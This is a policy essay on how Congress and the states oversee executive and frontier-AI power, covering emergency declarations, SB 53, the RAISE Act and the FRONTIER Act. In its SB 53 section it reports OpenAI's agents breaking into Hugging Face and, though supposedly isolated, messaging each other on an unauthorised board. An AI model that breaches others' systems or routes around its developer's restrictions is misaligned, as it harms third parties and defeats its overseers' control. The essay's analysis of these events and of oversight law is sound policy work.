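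In 1980 Congress cut the committees that received reports on covert actions from eight to two, because agencies had complained about leaks. It required the agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", as it had required of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. But it also let the President limit advance notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the two party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. To limit notice to this group, the President must first determine that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests require it.

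Briefing eight members of Congress instead of forty makes a secret easier to keep, but the eight may not understand what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. The Federation of American Scientists reported that Dennis Blair, a later Director of National Intelligence, told the committee the programme was not a covert action, so the limit to eight should not have applied. Most legislators would also be unable to evaluate a briefing on a frontier model's cyber capabilities unless they could bring an expert.

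#### A failure: the sale of arms to Iran

In January 1986 President Reagan authorised secret arms sales to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. He instructed the CIA's director not to tell Congress, and did not tell the eight congressional leaders himself. A loophole in the law let a president act without prior notice in some cases, provided he informed the committees "in a timely fashion". Officials then used some of the profits to supply the Contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom Congress had refused to arm. Congress had no chance to intervene until it learned about the sales ten months later, from a Lebanese magazine.

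In 1991 Congress began requiring presidents to authorise covert actions in writing and barred them from approving one retroactively. A president can still delay telling Congress about a covert action if he gives a reason later, so Congress's ability to restrain him depends on him reporting it.

#### A partial success: the study of CIA interrogations

In 2002 the CIA told the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee that it was using harsh methods to interrogate terrorism suspects. It did not brief the other members until September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush disclosed the programme. The committee began a full investigation in 2009 under Senator Dianne Feinstein. Staff with security clearances examined more than six million pages of CIA records at a secure site. In December 2014 the committee published a redacted summary of about 500 pages. It concluded that the methods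 had not been effective at getting intelligence and that the CIA had misled its overseers. The CIA disputed much of this. In 2015 Congress limited government interrogators to the methods in the Army's published manual.

The investigation came far too late to help the prisoners, and CIA officers improperly searched the committee's computers during it. Still, congressional staff handled a huge number of secrets, the public learned the main findings, and Congress changed the law. This was possible because the committee had its own investigators and read the original records instead of relying on briefings. For AI, the equivalent would be access to models and raw test results.

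The intelligence committees have never been as powerful as the Joint Committee, even though their right to information is written in the same words. The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional", and that view still dominated the debate when DeVine (2018) reviewed it for Congress. The Joint Committee probably did better because it controlled legislation on the Atomic Energy Commission and could reward the agency as well as punish it. DeVine also raises the possibility that many detailed inquiries burden the intelligence agencies and distract them from their work.

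### Emergencies that do not end

A president who declares a national emergency gains access to about 150 legal powers, most of which need no further approval from Congress, according to WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. These include the economic powers that Trump used for his tariffs. Congress tried to control such declarations with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which requires a president to say which powers he is using. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a renewal notice, and Congress can vote to end it at any time. Originally that vote did not need the president's signature, but after *Chadha*, Congress replaced it in 1985 with a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

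Presidents have renewed emergencies almost automatically. Of the 33 they declared under the National Emergencies Act from November 1979 to September 14, 2001, nine were still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). President Carter declared the oldest of the nine during the Iranian hostage crisis. The number in effect has also grown. It was 30 in February 2019, according to Aftergood's *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (2019). By January 2024 there were 39 under the 1977 economic powers act alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, and Rozenshtein's count for 2025 was more than 40.

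An emergency can outlast its cause without being an abuse. Many of these declarations support sanctions on terrorists, drug traffickers or hostile governments, and Congress might well have approved them if it had voted. But the annual deadline does little to make anyone ask whether an emergency is still needed. One emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the deadline was missed, and Trump simply renewed it in March.

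### Why a two-thirds vote seldom stops a president

Arms sales have a similar check. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the President must notify Congress of a large sale and then wait, usually 30 days, or 15 for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can block the sale by joint resolution. The President can skip the wait by declaring that an emergency requires the sale.

| To the end of 2025 | Resolutions passed by both houses | Vetoed | Vetoes overridden | Took effect |
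|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a national emergency | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocking an arms sale | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Congress came closest to blocking an arms sale in 1986, when it passed a resolution against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. The vote was 73 to 22 in the Senate and 356 to 62 in the House, both well above the two thirds needed to override a veto. Reagan vetoed the resolution, removed the portable Stinger missiles from the package and lobbied senators of his own party. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short. In 2019 Congress passed three more resolutions, against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed them all, and none won the support of a majority of all senators in the override votes.

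In 2019, Trump also vetoed two resolutions to end the emergency he had declared to pay for a border wall. The House fell 38 votes short of overriding the first veto. The only resolution to succeed ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, and President Biden signed it about a month before he had planned to end the emergency.

A president will normally veto a resolution against his own decision, and he then needs just over a third of one house to sustain the veto. His party almost always has that many seats, so Congress can overturn his decision only if many of his allies vote against him or he no longer cares about the outcome. His allies can sometimes prevent a vote. The 1976 act gives a resolution to end an emergency a fast route to the floor, with deadlines counted in days. In March 2025 House Republicans passed a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward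 those deadlines for the emergencies behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China.

Congress has more influence over arms sales than its failed resolutions suggest, since presidents sometimes change a deal to avoid a fight, as Reagan did with the Stingers. The State Department has also customarily shown planned sales to the leaders of the foreign affairs committees and waited while any of them objected. This informal review probably gave Congress more power over arms sales than the statute did. But the custom is not binding, and in February 2025 the Trump administration went ahead with an arms sale to Israel over the objection of Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee.

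*One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Presidents have little reason to ask Congress for legislation when an emergency power is easy to invoke and hard to cancel.

### When automatic expiry works

Expiry works better when Congress, rather than the President, has to renew the power. After September 11, Congress put an expiry date on a section of the Patriot Act that the NSA later used to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. When the section came up for renewal in 2015, Senate leaders wanted to extend it unchanged but did not have the votes. It lapsed on June 1, and the next day Congress passed a law that restored the power but ended bulk collection. Without the expiry date, opponents of the programme would have needed two thirds of both houses to end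 it over a veto, and they had never had that many votes.

The drawback of expiry dates is that useful powers can lapse too. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that inspected security at chemical plants to prevent terrorists from stealing dangerous materials. One senator objected to a quick vote, and the programme expired. If the government's authority to test whether AI models can help people make biological weapons had a similar expiry date, one senator could stop the testing.

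When a power expires, a president may also replace it with another. Congress let its main export control law lapse several times between 1983 and 2001, and presidents kept the controls in force by declaring emergencies. The Brennan Center for Justice lists six of these emergencies. Congress passed a permanent law in 2018, which Lutnick later used against Anthropic. That law removed the original reason for the emergency declared in August 2001, but the emergency was still in force in June 2026, nearly eight years later.

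Congress should therefore make any power to suspend or withhold a model expire after a short period, but keep routine testing and reporting requirements in force until it repeals them. The statute should also bar the President from using general emergency laws to suspend or withhold a model. A president who tried would then be in as weak a legal position as Truman was.

### How far AI resembles these cases

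In 1946 the government owned the atomic laboratories and materials, so a committee that could question one agency could learn nearly everything about the program. Companies own frontier AI, so if Congress required the Commerce Department to keep a committee fully informed, the committee would learn only what developers had told the department. The duty to inform would have to extend to the developers themselves. Commercial nuclear power after 1954 is a closer comparison, although the government had more influence over that industry than it has over AI. It owned the reactor fuel and lent it to the companies, which were very reluctant to build reactors without government insurance. AI developers want government contracts, but they can sell to the public without them.

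AI also has no material like uranium, which inspectors can weigh and guard. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which inspectors can count but which have many other uses. A thief can copy a trained model without removing anything. A committee could monitor the largest data centres roughly as the Joint Committee monitored reactors, but it could not control a model whose weights are public.

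AI changes much faster than reactors did. Nuclear companies needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to operate it, and the years between the two gave officials time to settle safety questions. The Senate took five years to investigate the CIA's interrogations, and AI developers would replace their models many times in that period. A one-year emergency would outlast the commercial life of some models. Even a 30-day limit would not have affected the export controls on Fable 5, which ended after 18 days. For orders that short, a prompt hearing before a judge would protect a developer better than a vote in Congress.

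AI's wide civilian use may be its most important difference from atomic energy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Joint Committee could keep atomic energy to itself because few other legislators knew or cared much about it. Almost every committee has a reason to care about AI, which affects schools, hospitals, banks and the armed forces. The other committees would constantly challenge a single committee with exclusive control. Such control would also be a mistake because companies would need to win over only 18 people, the number on the Joint Committee. Classified AI work is a much smaller subject, and a small committee with its own technical staff could oversee it. That committee could examine classified tests of cyber and biological capabilities, as the intelligence committees examine covert operations, while the rest of Congress handled other AI issues publicly.

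## State AI laws and the federal attempts to override them

States can pass their own frontier AI laws because Congress has not reserved the subject for a federal agency. It did so with radioactive releases, which is why Minnesota could not set its own limits on them. Three states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, though some duties under the Illinois law begin a year later. The Trump administration has been trying since December 2025 to override state AI laws without a statute, but it has not yet succeeded against any of these three.

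### Three laws from one template

All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's revoked reporting order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. MultiState (2025) described California's law as a shift from regulating the people who use AI to regulating the companies that develop it.

The laws are about "catastrophic risk", which the statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping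 the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes and how it protects its models' weights. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. The developer must follow its own framework and must not mislead the public about it, but no state sets a level of safety that a model must meet. An analysis for the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach".

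| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| What they owe | Framework, report on each new model, incident reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Same, plus registration every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Same, plus yearly registration, a fee and, from 2028, a yearly independent audit |
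| To whom | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The public, the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

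In all three states the deadline shrinks to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

New York's legislature originally wanted a much stronger law. The bill it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's law. The two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are now nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires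 a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" it. New York's new office can also add reporting requirements, so the two laws may diverge.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, is the audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and can read its unredacted safety documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

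No official in the three states can use these laws to delay or stop a release on safety grounds. New York and Illinois require large developers to register before operating a frontier model there, but the fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. The state laws therefore do not compete with a federal emergency power. They require disclosure and incident reporting, which federal law does not.

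### What California's law has produced

The first serious test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The statute's definitions make this unsurprising. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control, only if somebody dies or is injured. They must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The last category comes closest to covering this case, in which supposedly isolated agents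 exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. A lawyer could call that deception, but bypassing a restriction is not obviously the same as deceiving the developer who imposed it.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. Three states with the same definition will all miss the same incident, just as overseers who rely on the same evidence would. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, the day after it had traced the attack to its own agents and sooner than any of the three laws would have required, but another developer might not do the same.

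State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047, Wiener's earlier and broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, including a model acting on its own. Eight of California's members of Congress had written to Newsom about the bill, calling the dangers "hypothetical".

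OpenAI also wants a stronger law, and on August 22 it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company proposed that developers monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could defeat other organisations' security (Diario TI, *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*). Monitoring might prevent another such attack, but officials would still need to hear about any attacks it failed to prevent. A simpler amendment would require a report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers.

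Beyond this case, little information is public. California has a portal where developers and the public can report incidents, but the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) doesn't give the number of reports received. CalMatters (2025) explained that the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and that even the versions legislators see may omit what companies call trade secrets. Cal OES must produce its first anonymised summary in 2027. New York's first is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

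Published frameworks are easier to find but are weak evidence of SB 53's effect, because the largest developers were publishing them voluntarily before it passed, as the legislature noted in the statute. The law made the frameworks binding, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Unlike New York and Illinois, California does not have to publish a list of the developers it regulates.

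There is no official tally of enforcement actions under SB 53 or of the staff who work on it, but this does not prove that the state has done nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, is the fullest account of the law's first year. Its summary concentrates on how California should check companies' claims and mentions no penalty. Michael Chen, a coauthor, has since joined Cal OES, so the office has recruited at least one specialist.

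The law is weakest at checking those claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the statute gives officials no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Illinois's audits would address part of this problem, and California has separate legislation on AI auditors.

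### Why an executive order cannot displace a state law

In 2025, opponents of state AI laws added a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a budget bill in Congress, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to challenge state AI laws without a new statute.

The Constitution, federal statutes and treaties override state law. A federal regulation can too, but only if Congress has given the agency power to issue it. An executive order can do so only if a statute or the Constitution gives it that force. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas set aside its rules on criminal appeals, even to honour a treaty obligation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center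 (EPIC), who rightly says that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order instead tells officials to put pressure on the states in other ways.

The executive order created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. A judge can strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, but there is no federal statute on frontier models, so it is hard to find a conflict with California's SB 53. The government could argue that the state laws burden interstate trade. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pork sold there came from outside California.

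The First Amendment is probably the better argument. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped California from making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that requiring it to publish a safety framework also compels speech. But courts usually give states more freedom to require companies to disclose facts about a product, and safety test results are closer to such facts than opinions about hate speech are.

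Trump's order makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money that remains after a programme has paid for building networks. Congress had already approved this funding, as Government Technology noted. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear when a state accepts the money, so a condition the President adds later is open to challenge. A governor might still give in to avoid years of litigation, but the threat has not been a strong deterrent. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Connecticut and Illinois passed AI laws in 2026.

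On July 1, 2026, two days after the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss the Federal Trade Commission's members, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement would declare a law like Colorado's AI Act "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Congress lets the commission act against deceptive business practices, so a state law that forced a company to deceive its customers could be preempted. But a policy statement is only the agency's opinion of what the law means, and since *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to such opinions. The argument also applies poorly to SB 53, which forbids developers to make misleading statements about safety and so has much the same aim as the federal ban on deception.

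California's SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a Pentagon contract required a developer to keep an incident secret, the developer might not have to report it to the state. The President's officials could therefore override part of the law through contracts, although no such contract is publicly known. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, so the law offers no protection against the government's own use of AI, which is what Rozenshtein and O'Keefe mostly fear.

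### Colorado's retreat

Colorado is the one state where federal pressure may have worked. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on giving people notice. EPIC said the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The Federal Trade Commission used the original act as its example in July, after the state had replaced it.

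It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, the legislature had already postponed it once, and local businesses disliked it. Still, a state facing a well-funded company and the federal government in court has a reason to settle, even if its opponents' legal argument is doubtful. The White House had a similar advantage over Anthropic in June, when the export controls ended before a judge could review them.

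Colorado's experience is less relevant to the frontier laws because its act applied to many ordinary businesses that use AI, which gave it many opponents. California's SB 53 applies to a handful of developers, and one of the largest has asked the state to strengthen it.

### What a patchwork costs

Industry's best-known estimate of what state AI laws cost comes from Trevor Wagener, chief economist of a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). In November 2025 he estimated that the federal government would be about $600 billion better off by the end of 2035 if federal law overrode state AI laws. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

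The estimate depends almost entirely on those assumptions. About $561 billion of the savings, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects if companies adopt AI faster. Federal taxes take roughly 17% of national output, so the estimate implies about $3.3 trillion of additional output over the decade, close to 1% of everything the country will produce. For the figure to be right, state laws would have to reduce output by that much. A large number of strict rules on hiring, lending and medicine could conceivably do so, but it is very hard to believe that a law requiring a few rich companies to publish safety documents would.

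The count of bills has the same problem, since it covers state AI legislation in general, and only about 12% of the bills passed. At most one of the 131 laws in a November count, California's, could have been a comprehensive frontier safety law. Illinois was the third state to adopt one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and New York's governor did not sign that state's law until December 2025.

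Complying with differing state laws costs frontier developers little so far. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as adding to an "emerging patchwork", but a company can write one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. It must also file separate forms, pay two sets of fees and hire an auditor, which a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford.

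The case for uniformity is stronger for future state laws than for current ones. Other states may not copy California. If one state required developers to publish details of a jailbreak and another required them to keep those details secret, no company could obey both. New York's power to write further rules makes some divergence likely. Even filing the same confidential incident report in three states adds a security risk, because a thief could steal it from any of the three offices.

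The states have already provided a partial solution. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that are at least as strict. California and New York let officials decide whether to accept a particular federal rule, while Illinois accepts one only if it also requires independent audits. One federal form could therefore replace three state ones without preempting state law, but no such federal rule exists yet. Representative Trahan's proposed floor would also reduce the variation among state rules, though a company would still have to follow any stricter state law.

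### What the states add

State laws can test a policy before it applies to the whole country. *Trust but Verify* argues that SB 53 should generate evidence about AI risks for later laws, including federal ones. Policymakers could compare the effects of California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, New York's 72-hour deadline and Illinois's audits. The experiment has started badly, however, because New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident before California had published any results. Much of the evidence is also confidential, and the first summaries will describe models that developers have probably replaced.

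Companies experiment too. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure without dictating technical methods, which lets developers try different ones. It says this approach bases rules on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms. That is a good reason to avoid detailed technical rules in such a new field. But the Hugging Face attack was a demonstrated risk, and SB 53 did not require anyone to report it.

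Continuity is the states' clearest advantage. Biden's reporting requirement for developers disappeared on Trump's first day in office. A little over eight months later, Newsom signed a California law that restored some of it. Developers must summarize the risks from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law omits Biden's requirements to report who holds a model's weights and where computing clusters are, but Trump cannot revoke it. States can also weaken their own policies. New York cut its maximum fines by 90% before its law took effect, and Colorado abandoned much of its own law.

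State attorneys general can sue without the President's permission, and he cannot dismiss them. Since developers publish the same safety claims everywhere, New York's attorney general could act against a false one even if California's did not. This is the kind of redundancy Asterisk called for. But in each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a failure to follow a framework. The regulators in New York and Illinois can impose fines, but only over registration and fees. If all three attorneys general lack the will or the technical staff, nobody else can punish the more serious violations.

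SB 53 also gives safety staff much of the protection that the proposed federal whistleblower act would provide. An employee responsible for managing safety risks can report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general or federal authorities, even if the company has broken no law. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue directly. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

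The fines are the weakest part of these laws. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest developers. Companies still have some reason to comply, because several violations would cost more and a lawsuit could embarrass them in front of customers and investors. But smaller frontier developers, which must also report incidents, face no penalty under these provisions if they fail to, so a small company with a dangerous model has the least reason to report an incident.

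### Whether three states can decide for fifty

Developers do not build a separate model for each state, so a rule in one large state can shape the models everyone gets. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) calls California the lead US regulator of AI. Governor Newsom welcomed that role in his signing statement, quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, where he wrote of shaping AI policies "beyond our borders" in the absence of a federal framework. OpenAI describes a next step it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass compatible laws that later become the basis of a national standard.

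Rule-making by California, New York and Illinois is a form of concentration. They have about a fifth of the country's population, and all three have Democratic governors. A voter in Texas can help choose the President but has no say over California's governor, Gavin Newsom. If accountability depends on voters knowing whom to blame and being able to remove them, as Hamilton and Kagan thought, then most Americans have less control over California's AI policy than over Trump's. The three states' laws also share a template that grew out of the work of a group Newsom convened, so they do not reflect three independent judgements.

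But California can impose mostly information on the rest of the country. A safety framework published for Californians is just as useful in Texas, and it does not stop Texas from adding a rule or a Texan from using the model. The President, by contrast, showed in June that he could take a model away from everyone overnight. Congress can also override the states with an ordinary statute, but it would usually need two thirds of both houses to override the President. SB 53 also contains a clause under which it gives way to federal law. The concern would be much stronger if California could block a release or ordered developers to change how their models answer political questions for users everywhere.

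The three states restrict their own cities' power to regulate frontier AI, so their legislators evidently see some value in uniform rules when the state sets them. California bars new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

The arrangement disadvantages other states most in incident reporting. A hospital in Ohio may depend on a model whose failures have been reported only to California officials. California's law lets those officials share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but doesn't specify whether these include agencies in other states. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets the new office send reports to any other governmental entity. New York could therefore warn Ohio in 2027, but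 the law doesn't require it to.

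## Bills that would move authority into statute

Several proposals in Congress would put at least part of frontier AI policy into statute. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. Like most of the other proposals, it would leave the decision to stop a model with a department under the President. But officials would have to meet a stated standard and follow a procedure, and developers would have some right of appeal.

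### What developers would owe

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts towards the total. The bill sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI over the previous three years. Developers in each tier have its duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

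| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a compliance auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

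A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on a model and sold nothing would therefore need no framework or audit, even if it used the model internally to build more capable ones.

The computing threshold may also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so dangerous models may eventually fall below 10^26 operations. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so only Congress could extend the law to cover those models.

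The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company would find it harder to pass by promising very little. The licensed verifier would have the more difficult job of judging whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

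Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to Commerce. If it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The bill defines an incident more broadly than California does, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post by a writer who is not a lawyer, reads "loss of control" as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. That is a natural reading, and it would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face by July 23, two days after the company announced it. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer less willing to report could argue that it never lost control of agents it was able to shut down.

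Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general who opted in could sue as well, which would put some enforcement outside the President's control. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore delay a state's case by filing its own suit and pursuing it slowly.

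A June draft of the bill protected whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), but the version introduced in July does not. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. That slightly overstates the problem, since any member of the public could confidentially report an incident to Commerce. But the bill would give an employee who did so no federal protection against being fired.

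### The Commerce Secretary's emergency order

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover the model's release, its further development or the company's own use of it, and could apply to everyone or only to certain users. No official today has clear power over a company's internal use of a model, so the bill would expand executive authority as well as regulate it.

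The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the states do. Its standard is an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A judge might read "imminent" as urgent, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring a danger of harm within a fixed period.

The procedure has four stages:

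1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. He must show that adequate evidence supports the order, though he may choose the hearing officer.
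3. The provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. To keep the restriction, the Secretary needs a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days, and he can renew it as often as he likes if he makes a new finding each time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

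The most serious flaw is that no court can review a provisional order until a final order exists. If the Secretary withdraws the provisional order or lets it lapse, no judge will decide whether it was justified.

The bill makes an exception for claims that Section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. The exception does not clearly cover a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won in San Francisco. Judges usually want very clear wording before they accept that Congress has barred a constitutional claim from court, so such a case might still go ahead. But the developer would probably spend much of the 45 days arguing over whether the court could hear it.

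The Secretary could also act on little technical evidence. He must consult the under secretary but can overrule that official. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for assessing the danger in question, so he could avoid the requirement by not publishing any methods.

The President would face a much firmer limit. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, expressly including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued on that ground under export controls or emergency economic powers would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue at once. In Justice Jackson's terms, a president who ignored the procedure would be acting against the will of Congress. He could try to avoid the clause by citing another reason, such as espionage, and a court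 would then have to decide his real reason.

The bill does little about a Secretary who is too lenient. If a verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but he need not act or reply. His twice-yearly reports to Congress would list the orders he had issued but not the warnings he had rejected. Adding those warnings would take very little work, and committees could then ask about them.

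### Section 9(b) and Trahan's revision

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the provision's targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protection would probably remain in force because it falls outside the three areas.

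The word "new" is likely to cause disputes, because California could argue that SB 53, in force since January, imposes no new obligations. The sponsors' summary suggests they meant the opposite, but a judge would start with the text.

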